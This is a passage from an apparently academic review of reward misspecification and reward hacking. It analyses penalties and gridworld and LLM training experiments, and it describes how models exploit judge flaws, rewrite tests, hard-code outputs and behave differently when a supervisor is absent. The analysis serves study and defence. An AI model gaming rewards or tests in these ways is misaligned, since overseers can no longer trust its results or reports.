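They tested the dependence on M with a judge of 70 billion parameters, proxy models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the best gold score over a range of budgets. A curve in √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation with noise-free labels and about 95% with noisy labels. For the smallest model with noisy labels, a curve in log M fitted slightly better.

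The law implies that the safety margin grows slowly with the number of labels. If we ignore p and the constants, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 roughly doubles the useful KL budget, from 6.4 to 12.6 nats, and raises the attainable gain by about 40%. The theory explains why gains stop, but not why the gold score then falls. Its proxy equals the average true reward given the labels, so a policy that raises this proxy never lowers the expected true reward.

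Gao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. If the proxy is the sum of the true reward and an independent error, and these two are normally distributed with equal variance, then half of any gain in proxy score is a gain in true reward, and the true reward keeps rising. Since they saw it fall, the errors in their reward models must have been larger for the kinds of response that training favoured, or had a different distribution.

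### Heavy-tailed errors

Whether a KL penalty can work depends on the distribution of errors in the proxy reward. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the errors are light-tailed, meaning extreme values are very rare, the best policy reaches arbitrarily high true reward as the KL penalty weakens. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies reach arbitrarily high proxy reward with no more true reward than the reference policy.

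Suppose the error in the proxy reward is independent of the true reward and, under the reference policy, exceeds t with probability 1/t². An error above one million then has probability one in a trillion, and such errors average two million. A policy that produces these responses 0.1% of the time, and otherwise copies the reference, raises its average proxy reward by about 2,000 but leaves its average true reward unchanged. Its KL divergence from the reference is only about 0.02 nats, because the divergence grows with the logarithm of the factor by which the policy raises the probability of these responses. If the error were normal with a standard deviation of 1, giving errors above one million the same 0.1% probability would require a KL divergence of about 500 million nats.

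Kwa and colleagues searched for the highest-scoring inputs to existing reward models and found scores consistent with light tails. They warn that future rewards may have heavier tails, because heavy-tailed quantities are common in practice. Over-optimisation can occur even with light tails, because errors can still concentrate in the responses that training favours.

### Penalising changes in what the agent visits

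KL penalties usually compare action probabilities state by state. A single unusual action can take the agent somewhere the reference hardly ever goes, after which it may act just as the reference would there. In *Correlated Proxies* (2025), Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise changes in the policy's occupancy measure, the share of time it spends on each combination of state and action. They measure the change by the chi-squared divergence,

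χ² = Σ μ(s, a)² / μ₀(s, a) − 1

where μ is the policy's occupancy measure and μ₀ the reference's. If the agent spends 90% of its time in a situation where the reference spends 1%, χ² is about 80. The action that led there may have cost only 4.6 nats, once in the whole episode.

Their guarantee assumes that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation ρ over what the reference visits. Measured in standard deviations under the reference, the gains in average reward then satisfy

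true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)] / ρ

This is because the standardised proxy equals ρ times the standardised true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times a remainder uncorrelated with the true reward. A change in occupancy can move the remainder's average by at most √χ², so the remainder can add at most √(1 − ρ²)·√χ² to the proxy gain, and any gain beyond that must come from the true reward. With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a χ² of 1.5, the true gain is at least 0.33. If χ² is 4 instead, the bound allows a loss of up to 0.25.

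This penalty also handles the heavy-tailed example better. The shift that cost 0.02 nats has a χ² of about one million.

The assumption about correlation is easiest to meet when the reference policy is bad. Suppose a reference wanders 50% of the time in unsupervised episodes of Absent Supervisor, takes the detour 45% of the time and takes the shortcut 5% of the time. If each behaviour is treated as one option, the correlation between proxy and true return is 0.996, because wandering scores very low under both rewards. The formula guarantees that a policy which always takes the shortcut has a true return of at least 16, compared with −31 for the reference. Its actual return is 17, so the guarantee holds even though the agent still uses the exploit. If the reference instead takes the detour 90% of the time and the shortcut 10%, the correlation is −1 and the theorem does not apply.

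### What the reference has to get right

A KL limit bounds how far the true reward can fall. Aouad and colleagues prove that a policy within K nats of the reference gains at most σ√(2K), and by the same argument it loses at most that much. If the true reward is normally distributed under the reference, a divergence of half a nat can therefore lower its average by at most one standard deviation. The bound is relative to the reference, so it guarantees little if the reference itself performs badly.

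A KL penalty is also weak protection against rare disasters, which a normal distribution does not describe. A policy that raises the probability of some event from one in a million to 10%, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy, has a KL divergence from it of only about 1.1 nats.

Penalties of this kind work best against exploits that the reference seldom uses and that gain only a little proxy reward. If the reference uses an exploit with probability p, a policy that always uses it has a KL divergence of log(1/p) nats from the reference, however harmful the exploit is. In the earlier programming example, hard-coded programs passed 70% of the time and general ones 50%. With α = 0.1, a reference that hard-codes half its programs leads to a policy that hard-codes 88% of them. With the same proxy and penalty, a reference that hard-codes 1% leads to a policy that hard-codes 7%. Quantilisation,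 which samples from the reference's higher-scoring actions and is covered later, depends on the reference in a similar way.

The penalty would limit a good solution just as much. If the reference policy wrote an unusually elegant program 1% of the time, and such programs also passed 70% of the time, the trained policy would write them 7% of the time.

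## Experiments that tried these techniques on misspecified gridworlds

Researchers can measure both the true and the proxy return in the gridworlds described earlier, so they can see whether a technique helps when the reward is wrong. Leike and colleagues ran the first such experiments in 2017 with small neural networks. In 2026, Çağatan and Zhao trained language models in four of the same worlds and tried several remedies for the exploits they found.

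### Small networks with ample exploration

Leike and colleagues trained two agents, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each world. Rainbow explored by making random moves. Their share fell steadily from 100% to 1% over the first 900,000 steps, so about 455,000 of its moves were random. A2C explored through an entropy bonus with a starting weight between 0.01 and 0.1. The researchers reduced this weight to 0 or 0.01 over 500,000 steps in Absent Supervisor and kept it constant in Boat Race and the box-pushing and tomato worlds.

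Both agents learned the exploits in all four worlds. A lack of exploration cannot explain Rainbow's behaviour in Absent Supervisor. The map's 12 open cells form a ring, and an agent that moves at random reaches the goal by the detour, without touching the punishment tile, in about 14% of 100-step episodes. Rainbow must have taken the detour many times early in training, both with and without the supervisor, so it had enough experience to learn that the detour earns 6 points less than the shortcut when the supervisor is absent. Leike and colleagues report that they had to tune both agents a lot to get a high observed return, but they do not attribute the low true return to the agents or their settings. In DeepMind's summary of the work, they call the failures unsurprising because nobody had designed the agents for these problems.

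The experiment is a limited test of exploration. The researchers chose the entropy weights to raise the observed return and did not report how different weights affected the true return. They also ran 20 seeds per agent and dropped the worst quarter, because A2C's entropy sometimes collapsed. If they judged runs by observed return, they may have dropped some that always took the detour, since that policy has an observed return of 41 and the exploit has 44.

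Both agents solved Island Navigation, where the intended route earns the most reward, although each entered the water more than 100 times while learning. The same kind of exploration led to the intended behaviour in this world and to exploits in four others, depending on which behaviour earned the most.

### Language models before training

Çağatan and Zhao presented each grid to the model as text. The prompt showed the current grid and recent moves, told the model which symbol it was and listed the four possible moves. It did not mention the goal, the rewards or any safety rule. Episodes lasted at most 50 steps instead of 100. Four large models, with no training in these worlds, averaged the following returns over 100 episodes:

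| Model | Absent Supervisor (observed / true) | Boat Race (observed / true) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 14.8 / 0.4 | −19.0 / −14.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 28.1 / 13.4 | 9.4 / 12.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 22.5 / 5.4 | −19.9 / −9.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25.8 / 12.3 | 24.1 / 48.4 |

Perfect laps over 50 steps of Boat Race earn an observed return of 25 and a true return of 50. By that standard, Qwen3-235B-Thinking sailed almost perfect laps. (The paper lists the maximum observed return as about 50, which is right only for 100 steps.) In one episode, GPT-5-mini made some progress, then began stepping on and off a single arrow tile. It wrote in its reasoning that it had been oscillating, but carried on.

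In Absent Supervisor, each unsupervised step onto the punishment tile puts the true return 30 points below the observed return. The gaps in the table correspond to one such step in 45% to 57% of episodes, about as often as the supervisor was absent. Çağatan and Zhao describe this as specification gaming that appears without training, but the models had no information that the tile carried a penalty or that the penalty depended on the supervisor, so they may simply have taken the shortest route.

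Some of the Boat Race failures also look more like confusion than exploitation. When the researchers told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its true return rose from −9.1 to 22.0 and its observed return from −19.9 to 6.8. A model that was successfully exploiting the arrow tiles would have had a high observed return before it got this instruction.

### Training on the proxy reward

Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters using GRPO on the observed reward, with groups of four attempts, a KL penalty of 0.01 and a history of two steps in the prompt. They ran three seeds for the 7-billion-parameter model. They reported the 14-billion-parameter runs in Absent Supervisor and Boat Race before they had converged because those runs required so much compute.

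The returns after training are approximate, and the 7-billion figures for Absent Supervisor leave out one run of three that stalled:

| World and model | Before training (observed / true) | After training (observed / true) |
|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor, 7 billion | −50.0 / −56.0 | 25 / 10 |
| Absent Supervisor, 14 billion | −62.5 / −62.5 | 40 / 25 |
| Boat Race, 7 billion | −24.2 / −23.1 | 22 / 0 |
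| Boat Race, 14 billion | −35.2 / −28.7 | 22 / 0 |

The two smaller models also learned to step back and forth in Boat Race, and their true return in Absent Supervisor ended near zero. The 3-billion-parameter model sometimes did worse than the 1.5-billion-parameter one because it made mistakes copying the grid into its reasoning.

In Çağatan and Zhao's figures, training on the observed reward raised the true return of the 14-billion-parameter model by about 87 points in Absent Supervisor and 29 in Boat Race. These gains were large because the model had started out doing almost nothing useful. Çağatan and Zhao nevertheless write that such training fails to improve the true return and can lower it. Training did widen the gap between the observed and true returns, but this can happen even when the true return rises.

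Some of the difficulty came from something other than the reward. All the models did well in a world with lava, where the observed and true rewards agree, but in Island Navigation the three smaller models learned to head for the water. Çağatan and Zhao suggest that they mistook it for the goal, since entering either ends the episode. One run of the 14-billion-parameter model reached the goal reliably and scored about 45, but the other runs did not match it.

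### Did the models fail to find the safe policy?

Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failures to exploration. They argue that a language model can read the grid and pursue the nearest reward from the start, so it settles on an exploit before it finds the safe policy. Their paper does not check this explanation against the payoffs, so the calculations below do, assuming that the supervisor was present in half the episodes, as in the code that Leike and colleagues released.

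The explanation does not fit the 14-billion-parameter model in Absent Supervisor, which had found the safe detour and was using it where the proxy rewarded it. Always taking the shortcut earns an average observed return of 32, and the model earned about 40. Its true return was also too high for that policy, regardless of how often the supervisor was present. An episode that uses the shortcut has a true return of at most 17, and the model averaged about 25, so it must have taken the detour in at least a third of all episodes. Both returns match a policy that takes the shortcut whenever the supervisor is absent and the detour in two thirds of supervised episodes.

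The explanation may be right for the 7-billion-parameter model. Its returns of 25 and 10 are each 7 points below the returns from always taking the shortcut, so it could have taken the shortcut every time and wasted seven steps.

Always taking the detour has a true return of 41. The 7-billion-parameter model fell 31 points short of that, and the 14-billion-parameter model fell 16 short. The specification error accounts for 12 points of each shortfall. Search accounts for the other 19 points in the smaller model and 4 in the larger one. Further training could remove those last 4 points, but not the 12 from the specification error.

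The gap between the two returns does not show this improvement. Çağatan and Zhao say that the gap narrows at 14 billion parameters, but it is 15 points for both models in their rounded figures. Any agent that crosses the tile once in every unsupervised episode has an average gap of 15, whatever it does under supervision.

The models' results before training also cast doubt on the idea that they started out competent. In Absent Supervisor, the 1.5-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter models had an average observed return of exactly −50 for every seed, which is the score for using all 50 steps without reaching the goal. An agent that moved at random would reach the goal in about 62% of such episodes. These models must have become competent during training, probably by finding the shortcut and then repeating it.

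GRPO makes this kind of repetition likely. Suppose three attempts in a supervised group take the shortcut and one takes the detour. Their returns are 17, 17, 17 and 41, so the detour receives an advantage of +1.73, and a single discovery is enough to start reinforcing it. But if the model has learned to take the shortcut 99% of the time, only about 4% of its supervised groups will contain a detour. In an unsupervised group, the returns are 47, 47, 47 and 41, so the detour receives −1.73. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the 6-point disadvantage counts as strongly as the 24-point advantage. More exploration would therefore teach the model to take the detour under supervision and to avoid it otherwise.

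Exploration could help even less in Boat Race. Çağatan and Zhao call laps the globally optimal policy and say that training never samples it. Laps are optimal under the true reward, but under the proxy they only tie with the exploit of stepping back and forth, since both can earn at most 25 points. The trained models earned 22 proxy points with the exploit, and Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned 24 by sailing laps. A trained model that discovered laps could therefore gain at most 3 points of proxy return, and it could gain the same 3 by carrying out the exploit without wasted moves.

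Exploration seems to be the problem in Island Navigation, where reaching the goal scores 46 points and quickly walking into the water scores about −3. Before training, the models averaged between −2 and −8. Wandering for the whole episode would have scored −50, so they were probably already walking into the water.

### Finer credit with GiGPO

Çağatan and Zhao tested whether coarse credit was responsible by replacing GRPO with GiGPO, which also compares different actions taken from the same state. In both worlds for which they report the comparison, Absent Supervisor and Island Navigation, GiGPO settled on the same behaviour as GRPO. They conclude that credit assignment was not the main problem, because GiGPO can't compare the safe policy with others if the model never tries it.

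The main weakness of this test is that GiGPO also failed in Island Navigation, where the proxy ranks the intended route first. Its failure in Absent Supervisor therefore does not show that a misspecified reward causes finer-grained credit assignment to fail. The attempts may have been too similar in both worlds, or GiGPO may not have worked well with these settings.

GiGPO can help in a grid when the reward is correct. Feng and colleagues used it to train a 3-billion-parameter model to play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, from images of a 6-by-6 grid. The model solved 81.0% of the puzzles, compared with 67.1% under GRPO. Their main experiments used groups of eight attempts, whereas Çağatan and Zhao used four in their GRPO runs. Smaller groups give GiGPO fewer chances to compare different actions from the same cell.

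Even if GiGPO had worked perfectly, it would have favoured the shortcut in unsupervised episodes. Feng and colleagues discount later rewards by 0.95 per step, which makes the unsupervised shortcut worth 42.3 from the starting cell and the detour 25.8. The shortcut's lead is therefore more than 16 points, compared with 6 without discounting. Under supervision, the detour is still worth more than the shortcut, at 25.8 compared with 13.8.

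The sparse evidence on Boat Race also leaves open whether finer credit assignment would help. Çağatan and Zhao say GRPO's coarse credit makes the problem worse there, because a nearly complete lap gets much the same signal as the exploit. But the two behaviours earn the same rewards at each step, so an accurate step-level method would also give them the same credit.

A simple control would separate the effect of the wrong reward from that of poor search. The code from Leike and colleagues has an option that keeps the supervisor present in every episode, which makes the observed and true rewards identical. Researchers could first use this option to find settings in which GiGPO learns the detour faster than GRPO, then restore the random supervisor. If GiGPO still learned the detour faster when the supervisor was present but took the shortcut when the supervisor was absent, the wrong reward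 would clearly be the cause.

### Exploration prompts and longer histories

Çağatan and Zhao also tried a prompt that told the model to value information about the environment, consider which areas it had not visited and question whether the obvious move was best. In Absent Supervisor, the model explored more at first but settled on the shortcut after finding it. This is expected in unsupervised episodes, where the shortcut scores higher however often the model tries the detour.

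The researchers then lengthened the history in the prompt from 2 steps to 10, so that the model could notice when it was repeating itself. This did not help either. Absent Supervisor was a poor test of this idea, because its exploit takes three steps and involves no repetition. Boat Race would have been a better choice, although GPT-5-mini's behaviour there suggests that noticing a loop may not be enough to end it. The plotted runs with 10 steps of history also used the exploration prompt, so they do not isolate the effect of the history. The history listed only observations and actions, so the model could not use a longer one to see which of its past moves had earned reward.

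### Entropy bonuses

With an entropy coefficient of 0.01, the models converged on the same behaviour as without the bonus. Çağatan and Zhao mention one exception, the lava world, where performance was already strong. With a coefficient of 0.1, the models wrote incoherent text and their returns fluctuated at large negative values.

Leike and colleagues had used starting bonus weights in the same range without ruining A2C's performance. The weights are not strictly comparable because the two studies scale rewards differently. A2C's bonus also applies directly to its four possible moves, whereas a language model writes out its reasoning before naming a move and can collect most of its bonus by varying the wording.

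Çağatan and Zhao similarly conclude that this task requires sticking to a different route, which small variations between tokens do not achieve. The detour takes nine moves in the right direction, and a model that varies one move and then turns back learns nothing about the detour.

The paper includes no figures for the entropy runs, so readers cannot check whether the smaller bonus delayed the exploit or changed the true return during training. The two coefficients also differ by a factor of ten, so a value between them might work, though the useful range is probably narrow.

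The KL penalty complicates all these tests of exploration because it discourages the model from departing from its original behaviour. Feng and colleagues obtained their gains on household and shopping tasks with the same coefficient of 0.01, so the penalty alone probably did not prevent learning. It could still have made unusual routes rarer, and each test would have been more informative without it.

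### The missing test of a novelty bonus

None of the interventions rewarded the model for reaching new states. This is a serious gap in a study of exploration, because a novelty bonus can encourage the model to take a different route rather than choose different words.

The payoffs of Absent Supervisor allow a prediction. Suppose the agent receives b points the first time it enters each cell in an episode. The shortcut enters three new cells and the detour nine, so their unsupervised observed returns become

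shortcut: 47 + 3b
detour: 41 + 9b

The detour is better when b, the bonus per new cell, is above 1. If b is below 2, side trips into dead ends are not worthwhile, because each extra cell adds two steps. A bonus of 1.5 would therefore make the detour the best policy with or without the supervisor, and the true return, which excludes the bonus, would be 41.

A bonus that faded during training would also help the agent discover the detour, but once it had faded, the proxy would again favour the shortcut in unsupervised episodes. The permanent bonus avoids this only because the safe route happens to be longer. If the punishment tile were on the longer route, the same bonus would lead an unsupervised agent to cross it.

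## How sampling decides which flaw is exploited

Each gridworld in these experiments has one main exploit, and random moves are often enough to find it. A language model can write far more kinds of response, and the program that grades them may have many flaws that the model never encounters. Training can reinforce the use of a flaw only if the policy samples a response that exploits it and the program rewards that response. Poor exploration can therefore prevent a flaw from being exploited, as in the gridworlds, but only until the model samples a response that uses it.

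Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned this observation into a prediction that a designer can make before training. They studied language models that act as judges, marking mathematics answers right or wrong against a reference answer. Such judges sometimes accept empty answers, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". For each pattern of this kind, Lyu and colleagues calculated

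exposure = N × p × FPR

where N is the number of responses per training step. The propensity p is the share of the starting policy's responses that follow the pattern, and the false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of problems on which the judge accepts the pattern as a correct answer. Exposure is therefore the number of rewarded exploits to expect in one step at the start of training.

In one run with 256 responses per step, the model claimed special authority for its answer in 2.13% of responses, and the judge accepted 61% of those responses. This gives an exposure of 3.3, the expected number of responses per step that fool the judge with this pattern. Another pattern fooled the judge 90% of the time, but the model wrote it in only 0.59% of responses, for an exposure of 1.4. The model exploited the first pattern, although the judge was more vulnerable to the second.

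### Predicting the first exploit

Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, using GRPO with the judge's verdict as the only reward. They tracked 14 patterns, including gibberish, bare claims of correctness and text imitating a system message. They measured each judge's false-positive rates by submitting a typical string for each pattern as the answer to 471 problems.

Only 19 of the untrained model's 174,760 responses followed any of these patterns, so exposure would have been below 0.03 even with a judge that accepted them all. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by strings that followed the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these percentages across three starting models. This varied how often the model wrote a pattern without changing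 how often a judge accepted it.

The main experiment had 36 runs of 300 steps each and used seven judges in total. Twenty-four runs covered every combination of four judges, three starting models, and hard or easy problems. Nine more tested the other three judges on hard problems, and the last three used a model without seeded patterns. A pattern counted as exploited once the share of wrong but accepted responses that followed it had risen by at least 5 percentage points at two evaluations in a row. This happened in 12 runs.

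| Score calculated before training | Runs in which the top-scoring pattern was exploited first | AUROC, 24 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |

The AUROC is the chance that an exploited pattern scores higher than an unexploited one. In five of the 12 runs, the first exploited pattern had neither the highest propensity nor the highest false-positive rate.

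A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor predictor of its safety. One judge was 97.9% accurate, and the model its developers had fine-tuned to make it was 93.3% accurate. But the fine-tuned judge accepted the lone brace on 63% of problems, while the original model accepted it on only 13%. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original model in one run.

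Exposure also predicted when the first exploit took hold. In the 12 runs, the step at which this happened was roughly 280 divided by the exploit's exposure, so doubling the exposure about halved the wait. We would expect this if an exploit needs a roughly fixed number of rewards to take hold, although the actual number varied from 234 to 804.

Lyu and colleagues tested the formula more directly in six further runs. They seeded only two patterns in each run, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data, and chose each pair so that one pattern had the higher propensity and the other the higher false-positive rate. They recorded their predictions before training. In all six runs, the policy first exploited the pattern with the higher exposure, within the predicted range of steps. The judge accepted that pattern less often than the other in four runs, and the model had initially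 written it less often in the remaining two.

In four more runs, the researchers blocked one pattern with a rule, as a designer might patch a known flaw. The pattern with the highest remaining exposure won in three of the runs. In two of the four, they blocked the original winner, which delayed the first exploit by only 10 and 20 steps because another pattern took its place.

### Why exploitation occurred only on hard problems

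Problems counted as hard if the original model solved them once or twice in eight attempts, and as easy if it solved them five to seven times. In seven of the 12 pairs of runs that differed only in difficulty, the policy exploited the judge on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and no pair showed the reverse. Even patterns with an exposure of up to 9.4 did not become common on easy problems.

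Part of the reason is the way GRPO scales rewards. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight responses in a group, an accepted response has an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

This is the usual GRPO advantage, except that the standard deviation here divides the sum of the squared differences by seven instead of eight.

Early in training, the judges vulnerable to these patterns accepted about 20% of responses on hard problems and 64% on easy ones. The advantage is √(5.6/1.6) = 1.87 at q = 0.2 and √(2.52/5.12) = 0.70 at q = 0.64, so an accepted exploit gets about 2.7 times as much credit on a hard problem as on an easy one. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so its advantages would be 0.8 and 0.36, and the hard problem would still give 2.2 times as much credit.

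The judge also rejects some attempts at an exploit, and those receive negative advantages. Averaged over both outcomes, a pattern's advantage is proportional to

(FPR − q) / √(q(1 − q))

| False-positive rate | Hard problems, q = 0.2 | Easy problems, q = 0.64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | +1.03 | −0.06 |
| 0.90 | +1.75 | +0.54 |

A pattern that the judge accepts 61% of the time does much better than an honest attempt on hard problems, where honest attempts usually fail, but slightly worse on easy ones, where training makes it less likely. The model's ability to solve the problem therefore affects whether training reinforces an exploit. When Lyu and colleagues multiplied each pattern's average advantage by its propensity, the AUROC rose from 0.974 to 0.993, mainly because the new score was lower for patterns that had high exposure on easy problems but did not spread.

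Easy problems do not give complete protection, because a pattern with a false-positive rate of 90% still has a positive average advantage on them and might have spread in a longer run. The two sets of problems also came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

### What happens after the first exploit

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it does not predict which exploit will dominate later. In four of the six runs with two seeded patterns, the pattern that dominated first had the lower false-positive rate. In three of those four, the other pattern had replaced it by the end of training.

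The average-advantage formula explains these takeovers. Once the first exploit makes up most of a group, the group's acceptance rate q approaches that exploit's own false-positive rate. Another pattern can then become more common only if the judge accepts it more often and the policy still samples it. In the fourth run, the pattern with the higher false-positive rate had disappeared from the model's responses, so the first exploit remained dominant. More exploration at that stage could have brought that pattern back.

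The evidence comes from one model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on one kind of mathematics problem. The 12 main runs with exploitation shared just three starting models. None of the three unseeded runs led to exploitation, so the experiments show which of several available flaws a policy exploits first, but not how often a model would find one without seeding. A designer also cannot calculate the exposure of an exploit nobody has thought of, and a larger model may find exploits outside the 14 patterns.

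### How a model acquires the habit

Ordinary training data can introduce an exploit by accident. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models a number puzzle as two program files, one containing the puzzle and a space for the answer, and the other containing a test. A model could pass the test by solving the puzzle, changing the target number or rewriting the test so that it always passed. The proxy reward was for passing the test, plus a small reward for correct formatting, while the true reward was based on checking the arithmetic against the original puzzle.

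Only two of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues trained directly on the proxy learned to cheat. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, selected because they passed the test. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, had passed by cheating. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had not learned to cheat before, but after this fine-tuning and further reinforcement learning it cheated in 96% of its final responses. Removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning kept cheating near zero and led to the highest true reward of the remedies tested.

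The examples also seem to have affected how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat without examples, always changed the target number. Both methods pass the test, so a difference in false-positive rates cannot explain the choice. The models probably cheated differently because they sampled different methods, although they also differ in size.

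In smaller models, cheating began earlier when 10% or 20% of the fine-tuning examples contained cheating than when 5% did. But the effect of such examples varies between models. Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever cheated after fine-tuning on the same data as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In 2026, Shouli Wang and colleagues released CATCH, a programming environment with deliberate loopholes. Lyu and colleagues summarise its evidence as showing that the model's initial propensity to hack and the difficulty of earning reward both affect when hacking emerges.

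A model can also learn to exploit a flaw because the feature it rewards tends to appear in good responses. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a judge known biases by adding a bonus for features such as certain words or self-praise. In an instruction-following task, the model began exploiting favoured words at about step 116, a favoured format at step 301 and self-praise at step 478. Early in training, successful responses contained favoured words slightly more often than unsuccessful ones did, but self-praise much less often. As training makes successful responses more frequent, the features that happen to accompany them can also become more frequent, giving the model more chances to earn the bonus.

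In two of the eight combinations of bias and task, the model never exploited the bias. Wang and colleagues tentatively attribute this to how rarely the model produced the favoured behaviour. Once a model discovered a bias, how reliably it could produce the favoured feature seemed to affect how fast exploitation grew. When asked to use the favoured format, the model succeeded in only 66% of attempts, compared with at least 95% for the other features, and exploitation of the format grew most slowly.

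### Why the initial rate is not enough

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found that a model's initial rate of hacking does not determine when hacking becomes dominant. They recorded 325 runs on programming problems with loopholes and defined onset as the first step at which at least half the responses hacked the reward. Some models that hacked more often at the start reached onset later. For the same starting model, onset also depended on the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of responses per problem.

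Sampling more responses per problem could bring the onset of hacking forward, since exposure has N as a factor. Starting with easy problems could also make hacking dominate sooner. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems until late in training, when there are fewer correct responses to compete with the exploit. They built a simulator from a few smaller runs and used it to choose four better orders. In real training, these orders delayed the onset by an average of 96.6% compared with four simpler ones, and accuracy before the onset was slightly higher.

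Some behaviour spreads from one problem to another more easily than its initial frequency would suggest. In one environment, the model could see a few of the tests. Ordinary mistakes that happened to pass those tests were fairly common, and clear hard-coding of outputs was much rarer, yet hard-coding eventually dominated. A model can hard-code outputs wherever it sees the tests, while a mistake that passes on one problem may be useless on the next.

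In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) derived a general condition for exploits to become a larger share of accepted responses. A simple case is a policy with three options (a correct response, an exploit and a response that the checker rejects), each with its own adjustable parameter. In this case, the exploit's share of accepted responses grows only if the exploit is already more common than the correct response. If the policy gives the correct response 10% of the time and the exploit 5%, training favours the correct response even though both earn the same reward.

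Language models can depart from this simple case because they use the same parameters for many problems. At the original model's success rate, Lyu and colleagues' hard problems would have produced about 40 correct responses per step, more than ten times as many as the samples of many successful exploits. But each correct response solved only one problem, while the same empty string could earn a reward on nearly all of them. Moya and colleagues' general condition allows for this, because an update that favours correct responses over rejected ones may favour exploits even more.

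### Capability and difficulty

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made an early systematic study of whether more capable agents exploit a faulty reward more. They tested nine misspecified rewards in simulations of traffic, epidemic policy and blood-glucose control and in an Atari game. Across experiments, they varied the size of the agent's neural network, the length of training, the precision of its actions and the quality of its observations. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward but less true reward. True reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those the behaviour changed suddenly as the network grew.

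In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks merged into the traffic, while larger ones stopped the car on the slip road, so the more numerous cars on the motorway did not have to slow down. Tests on smaller networks would have given little warning of this. But greater capability was not always harmful. In the Atari game, when the proxy rewarded surviving without shooting, larger networks generally did better under both the proxy and the true reward.

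A comparison of two DeepSeek language models suggests that reinforcement learning can make exploits more common. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with shortcuts such as copying answers from a file intended for the grader. DeepSeek-V3 took a shortcut in 0.6% of cases (95% confidence interval 0.1–2.6%) and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0–18.5%). The two models share an architecture and initial training, but DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, whereas V3's later training relied mainly on examples. Other differences in the models' later training could explain part of the gap.

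All 13 models took shortcuts more often on harder versions of the tasks, although the shortcuts stayed the same. V3's rate rose to 3.9% and R1-Zero's to 22.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which took no shortcuts on the standard tasks, took them in 1.8% of the harder ones, but this increase was not statistically significant by itself. A low rate on easy tasks may therefore be a poor predictor of the same model's behavior on hard ones.

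Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, varied the difficulty of both the task and the exploit. They added a file system to text games and planted either a hidden file containing the solution or an error in the game's code. Most models cheated more often as they reduced the number of guesses in the word game Wordle from six to two, or made two other puzzles harder. Hiding the Wordle solution more deeply made cheating less common. Some models found the file only after several games, then almost always cheated again when they could remember earlier games. Curiosity might explain why a model opened a file, since most of the prompts did not forbid it, but it is a weaker explanation for using the solution repeatedly.

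These two benchmarks tested the models without training them, so GRPO's larger advantages on hard problems cannot explain the results. When an honest attempt fails or takes too long, a model has more reason to try other approaches and is more likely to find a shortcut. If the same thing happened during training, the model would sample more exploits on harder problems, and each accepted exploit would receive more credit.

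### Stronger judges

A better judge lowers the false-positive rate without requiring the model to explore less. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical and scientific questions, with a judge checking each response against a list of criteria. They compared a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, they looked at the criteria the judge had newly marked as met and measured how many of them three more advanced models all judged to be unmet.

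| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Stayed at 15–21% | Stayed at 19–28% |

With the weak judge, the model increasingly learned to satisfy the judge without meeting the criteria. The medical results followed a similar course for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, so larger models in this range did not exploit the weak judge noticeably more.

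The stronger judge could not correct for what the list of criteria left out. In the medical run with this judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the criteria, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged the responses as a whole. About 90% of the weight in the criteria rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Training made the responses more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. A judge can therefore apply a misspecified reward correctly and still reinforce bad behaviour.

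### A race between good solutions and exploits

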